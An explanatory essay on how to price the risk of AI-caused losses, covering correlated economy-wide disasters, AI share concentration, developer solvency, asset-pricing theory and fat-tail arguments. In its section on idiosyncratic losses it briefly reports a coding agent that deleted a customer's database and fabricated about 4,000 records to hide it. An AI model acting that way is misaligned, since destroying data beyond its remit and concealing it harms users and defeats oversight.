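A dangerous pathogen released in an AI-assisted attack could reach everyone without any shared software, because it would spread from person to person. People who had never used AI would lose their health, their work and their customers. A long failure of the electricity grid would be similar, since most businesses stop without power whatever software they run.

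Anthropic warned investors about this possibility in October 2026, in the document that a US company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company also told investors that its most capable models could help malicious actors pursue dangerous weapons, and that its safeguards might fail. Companies have a legal incentive to disclose every risk they can think of, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely these outcomes are.

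The COVID-19 pandemic suggests how large the losses from an AI failure could be. Trout and colleagues put its total cost to the United States at roughly $20 trillion in 2026 dollars, or about $60,000 for each American. More than half of this was direct harm to health, and much of that is a value economists place on death and illness, not a loss of savings. The remainder could still be close to $10 trillion, or a third of a year's output. After an AI failure of that size, most of the developer's shareholders would have lost far more than their share of the damages by the time a claim was made against it.

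An AI-caused catastrophe is the clearest case of an economy-wide loss, because the catastrophe itself would make the losses coincide, regardless of how many businesses use AI or how investors react. It is also the furthest from anything AI has done so far.

### A fall in AI shares and debt

Savers can lose a great deal from AI even without an accident. Companies have invested heavily in data centres and chips because they expect future profits, and their share prices depend on that expectation. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the return on the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 to the time of the estimate.

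That figure is a share of past returns, and the companies' share of the index's value is smaller, but it shows how closely an ordinary pension now depends on AI. If AI companies make up 40% of a $100,000 share fund and lose half their value, the saver loses $20,000. The earlier example had the same fall in other wealth, which roughly doubled the cost of bearing a $10 billion claim. An index fund of 500 companies does little to protect against this because so much of the money is in companies that would fall together.

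Technology companies have borrowed to pay for some of this investment, which exposes bondholders as well as shareholders. Pension funds and insurers buy bonds partly because they are supposed to be safer than shares, so losses on these companies' bonds would reach people who thought they had avoided the risk. Trout and colleagues point out that even an insurer that covers no AI risk could lose money on its investments. Insurers would then have less capital to pay claims of every kind.

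AI companies also depend on one another's spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Those commitments are future revenue for the companies that sell the computing power, and some of these companies have presumably borrowed to build the data centres. If a disaster left Anthropic unable to honour the contracts, its suppliers and their lenders would lose money too.

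How fragile this is depends on whether AI earns enough to justify the investment. Business customers spend much more on AI services than consumers do, and Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Mowshowitz reports. Those who suspect a bubble leave out business spending when they compare $400 billion a year of investment with about $12 billion a year of consumer spending, two figures that Trout and colleagues quote. Revenue is growing quickly enough that the investment may well pay off, but investors have already priced in further growth, so share prices could fall a long way even if the business kept expanding.

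An AI accident could cause share prices to fall if investors who had expected AI to spread into every business changed their minds. A loss that began with a few thousand victims would then reach nearly everyone with a pension. The fall in share prices would not by itself make the developer liable to anyone.

### How $100 billion of damage could cost trillions

Trout and colleagues describe a worst case along these lines. A disaster does around $100 billion of direct damage, and over the next five years the United States produces several trillion dollars less than it otherwise would have. If the shortfall is $3 trillion, the indirect losses are about 30 times the direct ones. The multiplication is supposed to work like this:

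1. The disaster shows insurers that their existing policies cover AI risks they never priced. They exclude those risks or charge much more for them, as some have already begun to do.
2. Many businesses need insurance before a lender will fund a project or a customer will sign a contract. Without it, they stop introducing AI or remove what they have.
3. Public trust falls, and governments restrict the technology.
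4. Investors sell AI shares and stop paying for data centres, whose construction has been a major source of growth. Credit becomes harder to get, and households that have lost savings spend less.

The report offers the terrorist attack of September 11, 2001 as a precedent. In 2026 dollars, the loss of life came to about $14 billion, the loss of property to about $42 billion, and the total, including lost output, to about $150 billion. Fear kept people from travelling and spending. Insurers excluded terrorism from their policies, so airlines and builders could not meet the terms of their loans and leases. As a result, aircraft stayed on the ground and large construction projects stopped.

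These figures support the mechanism but not a multiplier of 30. The total in 2001 was only 2.7 times the direct damage, a ratio that would turn $100 billion into $270 billion. The ratio would have been higher without government intervention, but most of the difference between 2.7 and 30 still has to come from something particular to AI.

The most likely candidate is the growth people expect AI to bring. The report uses an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise US output by up to 5.4% over ten years. If that gain built up evenly, and output otherwise grew by 2% a year, the gain over the first five years would be worth about $2.6 trillion. A disaster that stopped AI from adding anything for five years would therefore account for most of a $3 trillion shortfall. One that halved the gain would account for $1.3 trillion, and the rest would have to come from a financial crisis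 or a recession.

Some of the loss in the scenario would therefore be a gain that people never received. A missed gain affects the risk premium in the same way as becoming poorer, because the premium depends on how much worse off people are when the claim arises than they would have been without the disaster.

The scenario also assumes that businesses and investors lose faith in AI as a whole. If they blamed only one developer, its customers could move to a competitor and growth might barely slow. A whole industry can suffer for one company's accident, as nuclear power did after Three Mile Island in 1979. But coal and gas could replace nuclear plants, while a business that gave up AI would often have to return to slower and more expensive ways of working. A complete halt of five years is therefore hard to believe, although a pause of a year or two seems quite possible.

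The estimate of several trillion dollars is based on an analogy with models of large cyberattacks and has no probability attached. Trout and colleagues apply it to the United States alone in one place, and in another they refer to trillions across North America and Europe together. The estimate is best treated as a possible scenario.

The timing of the loss matters a good deal for shareholders. A $3 trillion shortfall spread over five years is about 2% of output over those years, and would raise the cost of bearing a claim by about 8% if everyone shared it equally. If it all fell in one year, output would be about 10% lower, and the full calculation gives an increase of about 50%. Investors who held a lot of AI shares could lose much more than 10% of their wealth, and the diversification argument relies on these investors.

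### The developer's ability to pay

The same event would also weaken the developer. A company that causes a catastrophe loses customers, its share price falls, and lenders charge it more or refuse to lend. Banks call a related problem wrong-way risk, which arises when a borrower tends to owe the most when it is least able to pay.

In 2025 Trout asked whether a sudden liability of $20 billion would bankrupt the leading developers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could easily have paid, but the sum would probably have bankrupted most of the start-ups. Anthropic and OpenAI might have raised the money if investors had stayed confident.

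Anthropic now looks much safer by this test. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, so it could pay $20 billion in cash. Its $1.5 billion copyright settlement was about 1% of the $131 billion. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover the settlement. This did not matter much because Anthropic could pay the rest itself.

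A catastrophe would be a harder test. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in cash and a business that investors value at $400 billion, and it owes victims $200 billion:

- If nothing else has changed, the developer can sell new shares to raise what it lacks. The victims receive everything, and the original shareholders keep $300 billion of value.
- If the disaster has also cut the value of the business by 90%, only $140 billion is left in total. The victims receive at most 70% of what they are owed and the shareholders receive nothing.
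- If suppliers also claim $200 billion for contracts that the developer can no longer honour, and their claims rank equally with the victims', the victims receive 35%.

Large companies with other sources of income are less exposed to this than companies that sell only AI. Alphabet would still earn money from advertising if customers abandoned its models, although its share price would fall and its cloud business might shrink.

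Insurance could fill the gap if there were enough of it. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company told investors its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for such an incident. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also believes that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given some indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, without an upper limit. A defect that hit many customers could lead to many indemnity claims at once.

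Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers a planned listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange. The listing would remove one weakness in the argument for placing losses on developers, because ownership would no longer be confined to founders, employees, venture funds and corporate partners. Losses from an ordinary lawsuit would be spread across more investors. But as index funds bought the shares, more people would own a small part of the company alongside shares in banks, retailers and other AI companies that would suffer in the same disaster, so their stake would lose value along with the rest of their wealth.

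### AI losses that stay idiosyncratic

Most of the harm that people have sued over so far has little connection with the state of the economy. Air Canada had to honour a discount after its chatbot invented a refund policy. A coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's database and created about 4,000 false records to hide it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over false statements by its AI search feature that allegedly cost Wolf River tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have sued over deaths, and authors over copyright. These claims would have arisen in much the same way in a boom or a recession, so a diversified shareholder can bear them at close to their expected value.

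A rapid rise in the number of claims does not change this. Trout and colleagues report that American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, 140% more than in 2024. The total is rising because more people use AI, and investors can see the trend and price it into the shares. One estimate in the same report suggests that AI is becoming safer per use. Between 2023 and 2025, an index of incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the period. The data are noisy, and small incidents dominate the average, so it can improve while the worst possible incident becomes more serious.

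Changes in the law are a less obvious case. A single court ruling that made developers liable for a new kind of harm would raise the claims against all of them at once. Insurers have reason to worry about this, because unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. But such a ruling would mostly move money from developers and their insurers to the people harmed. National wealth would hardly change, apart from legal costs and any effect on future investment. A broadly diversified investor would therefore lose much less than one who held only AI shares.

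Nobody can yet tell from data how much of the total expected loss from AI comes from ordinary claims like these and how much from rare disasters that would make everyone poorer, because no AI failure has caused an economy-wide loss. Trout and colleagues believe that no more than fifty people in the world work full-time on failures that arise among many agents. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, and some coauthors work for insurers or AI companies. Their commercial interest is a reason for caution about the report's larger figures, although Trout and colleagues are also frank about how little anyone has measured.

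Insurers have dealt with a similar lack of data on cyberattacks by writing detailed scenarios. Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have described specific attacks on cloud providers and estimated what each would cost. Trout and colleagues want modellers to do the same for AI, estimating the largest probable loss and the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years, and describing how one failure would lead to others. Until they do, any figure for the correlation between AI losses and the wider economy will depend mainly on which scenario its author finds plausible.

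## Pricing a loss by the state of the economy in which it falls

A scenario can describe how much damage an AI failure would do and how much poorer it would leave people. To calculate the cost of bearing a claim, economists also need to know what a dollar is worth to people who have just become poorer. They get this from consumption-based asset pricing, which Gollier credits to Mark Rubinstein (1976), Robert Lucas (1978) and Douglas Breeden (1979). The theory explains the prices of shares, bonds and insurance by how much people can consume when each pays out, and it can price a loss in the same way.

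### One saver's choice

In *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, the opening chapter of a finance textbook, Cochrane derives the theory from one person deciding how much to save. The person consumes c₀ this year and an uncertain amount c₁ next year. An asset costs p today and pays an uncertain amount x next year.

1. Buying one more unit of the asset means consuming p less today. This costs the person p × u′(c₀), where u′ is the value of one more dollar, as in the proof of the Arrow–Lind theorem.
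2. Next year the person can consume x more, which is worth x × u′(c₁) at that point. Because people would rather not wait, the person scales this down by a number δ, slightly below 1. The expected gain is E[δ × u′(c₁) × x].
3. If the gain is larger than the cost, the person buys more of the asset. If it is smaller, the person sells some. The person stops when the two are equal.
4. Dividing both sides by u′(c₀) then gives p = E[m × x], where m = δ × u′(c₁)/u′(c₀).

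The quantity m is the stochastic discount factor, the weight that converts a dollar in a given future state into its value today. With constant relative risk aversion, it equals δ × (c₁/c₀)^(−γ), so the lower future consumption c₁ is relative to current consumption c₀, the higher m is. It is called stochastic, or random, because nobody knows today how much people will consume next year. The same m applies to every asset the person can trade.

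*Empirical Asset Pricing* (Campbell 2014) defines the weight through prices instead. The discount factor for a disaster is the price of a contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens next year and nothing otherwise, divided by the probability of the disaster. If a disaster has a 1% chance and would cut everyone's consumption by a fifth, then with γ at 4, a dollar in that disaster would be worth 2.44 times as much as usual, as in the earlier example. Ignoring time discounting, people would pay 2.44 cents for a contract with an expected payoff of one cent.

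The expected value splits just as it did in the Arrow–Lind proof:

p = E[m] × E[x] + cov(m, x).

E[m] is today's price of a certain dollar next year, so the first term is the expected payoff discounted at the safe interest rate. The covariance term adjusts this for risk. Shares tend to pay well when people are comfortable and m is low, so they sell for less than their discounted expected payoff. Fire insurance pays when the policyholder's house has burned down, and people pay more for it than they expect to get back. An AI developer's shareholders who owe damages during a disaster are like someone who has sold such insurance.

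The asset's own volatility does not appear in the formula because it hardly matters to someone with a small share, as in the Arrow–Lind theorem.

### The puzzle of the return on shares

Economists can test the theory on share returns. For modest fluctuations in consumption, an asset should earn more than the safe interest rate by γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, times the variance of consumption growth, times the asset's consumption beta, which measures how strongly its payoff moves with aggregate consumption. In rich countries since the 1950s, the standard deviation of annual consumption growth has been about 2%. With a beta of 1 and a γ of 4, shares should return 4 × 0.02², or 0.16 percentage points, more than government bills each year. They have returned about 7 points more. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott drew attention to this gap in 1985, and economists call it the equity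 premium puzzle.

Closing the gap would take a γ of about 175. Other calculations give 40 or 50, and Cochrane gets 250 after allowing for the weak correlation between share prices and consumption. People do not behave as if their risk aversion were anywhere near this high. To avoid a coin toss to gain or lose $10,000, someone with $100,000 would pay about $1,000 if γ is 2, $2,000 if it is 4, $2,900 if it is 6 and $8,700 if it is 50.

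### Rare disasters

In 1988 Thomas Rietz proposed that shareholders earn a high return because they risk losing a great deal in a rare collapse like the Great Depression. Few economists accepted this, mainly because they thought the disasters he assumed were too frequent and too large. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, checked these assumptions against the historical record.

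Barro looked for falls of at least 15% in output per person in 35 countries between 1900 and 2000. He used output because long records of consumption are scarcer. Each fall is measured from the start of a crisis to the bottom, however many years that took. He found 60 in 3,500 country-years, or 1.7% a year. They ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%. Output per person fell by 31% in the United States between 1929 and 1933, and by 64% in Germany and Greece during or just after the Second World War. Barro left out five falls that followed the world wars, when governments demobilised their armies but household consumption mostly did not fall.

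In Barro's model, a disaster cuts consumption and company profits by the same fraction b. A dollar is then worth (1 − b)^(−γ) times as much as usual, and shareholders demand extra return for losing money at such a time. Government bills also lose value in some disasters, usually through wartime inflation. Barro assumes that this happens in 40% of them, which leaves 60% in which bills are the safer asset. The disasters therefore add

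0.017 × 0.6 × the average of b × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

to the annual premium on shares. The square bracket is the extra weight that people put on a dollar in the disaster.

With γ at 4, disasters raise the predicted premium from 0.16% to 3.6%. Companies borrow, and their lenders have first claim on whatever is left after a disaster, so shareholders bear more of the loss. With a typical amount of company debt, the predicted premium rises to 5.4%, fairly close to the observed 7%. The possibility of disaster also makes people more eager to hold safe assets, which lowers the predicted return on government bills from an implausibly high 12.7% to 3.5%, although actual bills have returned less than 2%.

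In a run of years without a disaster, the model gives a premium of 5.9%, only half a point higher than the average over all years. So investors can demand a high return throughout a long calm period because a disaster remains possible.

Most of the premium comes from the worst disasters. If all 60 disasters had been of the average size, 29%, the model would give a premium of about 1% before company debt, compared with 3.6%. Applying the formula to each entry in Barro's list shows that the ten falls of 45% or more, all from the Second World War, account for about 85% of what disasters add to the premium.

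### What a dollar is worth in a disaster

The table gives the weight (1 − b)^(−γ) for falls in consumption of different sizes. The last column shows the approximation used in the earlier covariance calculation, that a dollar's value rises by γ times the fall.

| Fall in consumption | γ = 2 | γ = 4 | γ = 6 | Approximation at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
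| 25% | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 4 | 16 | 64 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 4.6 |

The approximation is a straight line, while the true weight curves upwards. Written out in full, the weight is

(1 − b)^(−γ) = 1 + γb + γ(γ + 1)b²/2 + further terms,

and the approximation keeps only the first two. For a 20% fall with γ at 4, the series runs 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.16 and so on, adding up to 2.44. The missing terms are a nuisance at that size. For a 50% fall they are most of the answer, since the third term alone (2.5) is already larger than the second (2).

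In the earlier example, a developer had a 1% chance of owing $10 billion, and each of its 100 million shareholders would lose a fifth of their other wealth at the same time. If their consumption also falls by a fifth, a dollar is worth 2.44 times as much to them in the disaster as in normal times. Multiplying the expected loss of $100 million by 2.44 gives $244 million. But the shareholders would pay to escape the loss with dollars they hold for certain, and a certain dollar is worth slightly more than a dollar in normal times because they would also have it in the disaster. Its value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2.44, or 1.014. Dividing $244 million by this gives $241 million, the amount they would pay to escape the loss.

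| γ | Expected loss | Covariance approximation | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 million | $140 million | $155 million |
| 4 | $100 million | $179 million | $241 million |
| 6 | $100 million | $219 million | $371 million |

If other wealth fell by half instead, the approximation with γ at 4 would give $298 million and the full calculation $1.39 billion. The correction for certain dollars also matters more as the disaster gets worse. With a 90% fall and a weight of 10,000, the shareholders would pay about $9.9 billion to avoid a $100 million expected loss, rather than $1 trillion, because they would value nearly every dollar they own for what it could do in the disaster.

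Uncertainty about the size of the disaster raises the cost too. Suppose the bill arrives during a disaster drawn at random from Barro's 60. The average of the 60 weights is 7.7, so the shareholders would pay about $720 million. A fall of average size has a weight of only 3.9, which would give a price of $380 million.

These figures apply to a small loss on top of a disaster, not to the disaster itself. In *Applying the Basic Model*, Cochrane warns that analysts often forget this and use the formula for projects that are too large. Each shareholder's part of the claim in the example is $100, which is small enough. But suppose a government wants to know what people would pay to prevent the whole disaster, which has a 1% chance of costing each of them $20,000. Weighting the expected loss of $200 each by the value of a dollar after the disaster gives $481, but the full utility calculation, as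 before, gives only $316. The weighting gives too high a figure because it values every dollar of the loss like the first one recovered, which is worth 2.44 ordinary dollars to someone who has lost a fifth of everything. Each further dollar recovered is worth less, falling to one ordinary dollar for the last.

### The same method applied to geoengineering

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, use the method to price a disaster that has never happened. They study solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, but carbon dioxide stays for centuries. If a programme stopped suddenly, for example after a war or a political backlash, the warming it had been offsetting would arrive almost at once.

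In the model, a programme starts when warming reaches 2°C and has a 0.5% chance each year of stopping permanently. That chance stays constant, but the damage from stopping grows as carbon builds up while the programme runs. At a concentration of 600 parts per million, an abrupt stop destroys 1% of the economy's productivity. At 700 the loss is 5.4%, and at 800 it is 12.5%, in addition to the harm from the warming itself.

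Hartzmark and Shue multiply the 0.5% annual probability by a weight, the value of a dollar after the stop, which is (1 − b)^(−γ) with γ at 8. If they count only the lost productivity, the weight is 1.08 at 600 parts per million, 1.55 at 700 and 2.9 at 800. Investors therefore price the event as if its annual probability were 0.54%, 0.78% and about 1.5%, respectively. The renewed warming lowers consumption further, which raises the priced probability above these figures. Hartzmark and Shue also test a loss of 25% at 800 parts per million, twice the original loss, and the weight more than triples to 10.

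The cost of bearing an AI claim could grow in the same way. If businesses depend more heavily on one developer's model, its failure will leave people poorer, so each dollar of damages will be harder to bear even if failure is no more likely.

The premiums can also be tiny. Just after a programme starts, it masks little warming, and the risk of its stopping adds only 0.005 percentage points to the annual return that investors require from fossil fuel companies. Renewable energy companies gain value if the programme stops, so investors accept an annual return about 0.006 percentage points lower. The premiums are small because consumption would barely fall, even though the stop would affect the whole world on the same day.

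The results depend heavily on γ. Hartzmark and Shue describe a γ of 8 as within the range of research on rare disasters, but Barro used 3 and 4. With γ at 4 instead of 8, the weight at 800 parts per million drops from 2.9 to 1.7. Hartzmark and Shue also discount people's welfare at 2% a year and company profits at 4%, rather than deriving interest rates from people's preferences as the full theory would require.

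### The dispute over γ

The equity premium puzzle is a good reason to distrust the theory. When Cochrane tried to explain the returns on ten groups of American shares, sorted by company size, the best fit required a γ of 241. Even then, the errors were about as large as the differences in return the theory was meant to explain. Adding rare disasters to the model lowers γ to a believable number, but sceptics can fairly object that Barro added them after the model had already failed.

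Even when the model includes disasters, its fit is sensitive to γ. Lowering γ from 4 to 3 cuts the premium on shares from 5.4% to 2.4%, and Barro needs a γ of 4.3 to match the observed 7% exactly. The required γ would be 10 if every disaster were a fall of 25%, and 3.3 if every disaster were a fall of 50%. Inferring γ from the return on shares therefore requires knowing how bad disasters are.

Barro supports the choice of 3 or 4 with separate evidence. Most finance economists put γ between 2 and 5, and patterns of saving suggest a similar range. If γ were much below 2, countries would save a much smaller share of their income as they grew richer, which they don't. If it were much above 4, people would save less than they do.

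Saving rates are evidence about attitudes to risk only because γ in the standard model measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike having less in one year than in another. But a person might hate gambling and still be content to live frugally now and well later. Some economic models separate the two dislikes, and in those models saving rates are weaker evidence about attitudes to risk.

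This dispute changes the size of the premium for an economy-wide AI loss but does not remove it. At γ = 1, which is below almost all estimates, the shareholders in the example would still pay $125 million to escape an expected loss of $100 million. At γ = 8 they would pay $568 million. The puzzle is not evidence for a low figure either. Cochrane lists three possible explanations: people are much more risk-averse than economists thought, shareholders in the late twentieth century were lucky, or something is badly wrong with the model. The first would make the AI premium far larger than $141 million. The second would make it smaller, by removing one reason to believe in a high γ. The premium would disappear only if people valued a dollar equally in good times and bad, which hardly anyone believes.

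### How much a few disasters can prove

Of Barro's 60 disasters, 47 belong to the First World War, the Great Depression or the Second World War, so there are fewer than 60 separate events. Barro suggests in a footnote that one could count just these three, which gives a rate of 3% a year. With only three events in a century, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 9% a year under the usual statistical assumptions. The predicted premium on shares is nearly proportional to this rate, so it is almost as uncertain.

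More data have helped somewhat. Barro and Ursua (2011), in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, extended the records to 28 countries for consumption and 40 for output, and still matched the average premium on shares with a reasonable γ. But the Second World War, which accounts for most of the premium, is a single event however many countries the records cover.

The frequency of moderate disasters is also a poor guide to the frequency of extreme ones. The blog post *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe* quotes a calibration in which the economy suffers a shock about every 1.4 years, with an average loss of about 4%. In that calibration, the annual chance of a loss of 15% or more is 1.7%, exactly Barro's figure. But its formula puts the annual chance of a loss of half or more below one in a million, whereas Barro found falls of at least 45% in about one country-year in 350. Estimates of what disasters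 cost can therefore differ enormously even when they assume the same overall frequency.

This weakness matters less for pricing a claim against an AI developer than for explaining share prices, because the weight on a dollar depends on γ and how far consumption has fallen, not on how often such falls have happened before. An analyst who estimates that a particular AI failure would cut consumption by a fifth can calculate the weight without data from the 1930s. History still helps in judging which falls are plausible and whether γ is about right, but it does not give the probability of the AI failure itself.

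### Market prices and what society should pay

Even a perfect reading of market prices would not settle how much society should pay to avoid a loss. One reason is that prices combine people's beliefs with their needs. Campbell shows that what an investor will pay for a contract that pays $1 in a disaster is the probability the investor assigns to the disaster, multiplied by how much a dollar would be worth to that investor if it happened. A price of 2.44 cents could mean that investors give the disaster a 1% chance and expect it to make a dollar 2.44 times as valuable, or that they give it a 2.44% chance and expect the value of a dollar to stay the same. If investors underestimate the chance of an AI disaster, the market premium for bearing that risk will be too low, and so will the premium of any government that copies it.

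Prices also reflect only the consumption of the people who trade. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote to Chen's specification except for the preface, gives an example. A sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. With γ at 4, the household then values a dollar at 3.2 times the usual amount. Using total consumption instead would give a weight of 1.5⁻⁴, or 0.2, about a sixteenth of the household's actual weight. The household cannot insure itself by buying a share of the winners' gains, because founders and early investors hold much of the valuable AI capital privately.

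Unequal losses matter in an ordinary disaster as well. Suppose average wealth falls by 20% because half of the shareholders lose 40% of their wealth and the other half lose nothing. The average weight rises from 2.44 to 4.36. Shareholders who don't know in advance which half they will be in would pay about $420 million to avoid the $10 billion claim, compared with $241 million when everyone loses 20%. If all the developer's shares belonged to people who lose nothing in the disaster, they would pay close to $100 million to avoid the claim.

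Instead of using market prices, a court or government can apply the weights directly to its own estimates of who would lose and how much, and use share prices only as a rough check on γ. The US Office of Management and Budget accepted a version of this in 2023, when it advised agencies to convert uncertain benefits into the certain amounts that people would consider equally good, and then discount those at a safe rate of 2%. Gollier objects that the adjustment for risk will be too small if the analyst's model leaves out extreme events. The principle itself is not very controversial among economists. In an international survey that Gollier helped run, more than 75% of respondents wanted each project's discount rate to reflect its risk.

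## Where pricing breaks down: fat tails and extinction

A court or government that weights losses by its own estimates has to decide how extreme an event to include. The value of a dollar rises so steeply in a disaster that an event that seems too unlikely to matter can account for most of the weighted loss. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some common assumptions, no cutoff is extreme enough to make the events beyond it safe to ignore.

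### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much people would give up today to have one more certain dollar in the future. The answer is the average of the stochastic discount factor over everything that might happen. His "dismal theorem" states that this average can have no finite limit. The argument goes as follows:

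1. Measure changes in consumption on a logarithmic scale, so that falling from 100 to 10 and falling from 10 to 1 are steps of equal size.
2. If outcomes on this scale follow a bell curve and people know how wide it is, extreme falls become unlikely so quickly that the average is finite.
3. In practice people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true width may be larger than it looks. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into one with a fat tail, in which the probability of a fall shrinks only as a power of its size.
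4. The value of a dollar grows exponentially with the size of the fall, and exponential growth eventually outruns any power.

For example, suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of losing at least 90% of consumption, and the probability of larger falls shrinks with the ninth power of their size on the logarithmic scale. Weitzman's model gives a tail of this shape when data and prior knowledge together amount to ten observations. With γ at 4:

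| Consumption falls to this fraction or less | Probability | Value of a dollar at that fraction | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 512 million | 100 million | 0.2 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 20 billion | 1 trillion | 51 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 262 billion | 10,000 trillion | 38,000 |

A dollar in normal times has a value of 1. The last column shows the minimum amount that falls in consumption of each size or worse add to the average value of a dollar, and this amount keeps growing as the falls get larger. More data would only move the problem to more extreme falls. If the probability shrank with the hundredth power, the product would decrease at first, then start growing once consumption reached about a hundred-billionth of normal. Nobody could live on that little, which is a good reason to doubt that the infinite average describes anything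 real.

Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen risks that might be comparable to catastrophic climate change. He worries less about asteroids, because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth, and less about genetically modified crops, because natural selection has already tried countless mutations. Advanced AI has neither a long record nor a history of testing by natural selection, so by Weitzman's reasoning it is more like climate change than like asteroids or modified crops.

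The theorem does not apply to a risk that can affect only a small part of people's wealth. It does apply to a claim against an AI developer, even though limited liability caps what shareholders can lose on their shares. This is because the value they put on those dollars depends on the rest of their wealth, where losses have no such cap. The theorem stops applying in the very worst cases, when the developer's shares are already worthless and a further claim costs their owners nothing.

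### The conditions it needs

William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem needs unusual conditions. The value of a dollar has to grow without bound as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of very low consumption has to shrink more slowly than that value grows. He made this argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) and *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011).

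A fat tail does not by itself make the average value of a dollar infinite. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability follows a power of consumption rather than of its logarithm. The average is finite if each halving of consumption is more than 2^γ times less likely than the one before. If γ is 4, a fall to a quarter of normal consumption must be more than 16 times less likely than a fall to half.

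Nordhaus also disputed the first condition. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however unlikely it is to hit. No society behaves like this, and people accept small risks of death every day.

For evidence on the second condition, Nordhaus examined output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. He judged this tail too thin for the theorem to apply. But these were national disasters, and the countries could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it. A worldwide AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to help.

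Another objection is that an infinite value for the first dollar does not justify unlimited spending, because the next dollar is worth much less once people have set aside some wealth for the disaster. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts the mathematics but points out that it assumes people can move wealth into the disaster with certainty. If every precaution might fail, even the total they should be willing to pay can be unbounded. That condition seems to hold for AI, since no store of food or money is sure to survive every possible failure.

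Millner concludes that only the objection to infinitely bad outcomes is robust. The empirical evidence is also mixed. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimates how fat the tail is in published figures for the damage from a tonne of carbon and in three climate-economy models. Two of the models do not support the theorem, the third supports it at low discount rates, and the published figures give it qualified support.

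### A limit based on the value of life

Weitzman removes the infinity himself by assuming that people die if consumption falls below some minimum, and that death is bad but not infinitely bad. He infers the minimum from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who would give up 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying values their life at V = 100 years of consumption, which is roughly what studies of such choices find. The minimum, as a fraction of normal consumption, is then

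[1 + (γ − 1)V]^(−1/(γ − 1)).

With γ at 4 and V at 100, this minimum is about 15% of normal consumption, and a dollar is never worth more than about 2,000 times its usual value. The events in the table above now contribute almost nothing. But Weitzman thinks the value of civilisation, per person, may be far higher than the value of one life. If V is 1,000, the minimum drops to 7% and the highest value of a dollar rises to about 43,000 times its usual value. The answer is finite but depends heavily on V, which nobody knows.

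The same model gives the fraction of consumption, w, that people would pay to remove a probability p of a catastrophe that kills everyone:

(1 − w)^(1 − γ) = 1 + (γ − 1)pV.

| Payment to remove a 0.5% chance of extinction | V = 100 | V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 33% of consumption | 83% |
| γ = 4 | 26% | 60% |

Weitzman reports the 83% figure. Raising γ reduces the payment, although a higher γ usually makes people more cautious. In this model, the loss from extinction comes from V, and γ mainly determines how painful it is to give up consumption to prevent it.

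### Several catastrophes at once

These calculations treat one catastrophe as if it were the only one. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show why this can mislead even when all the numbers are finite. In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen at a known future date, and each would halve consumption. With γ at 2:

- If only one disaster threatened, people would give up 33% of their consumption, now and at that date, to prevent it.
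- With both threatening, they would give up 40% to prevent either one, because the other will leave them poorer and make each dollar more valuable.
- They would give up 60% to prevent both, not 80%, because paying for the first leaves them less to spend on the second.

Suppose preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, because people would pay 40% to prevent either disaster alone. But once they have prevented one, they would pay only a third of their remaining consumption to prevent the other, which is less than it costs. They do best by preventing one and accepting the other.

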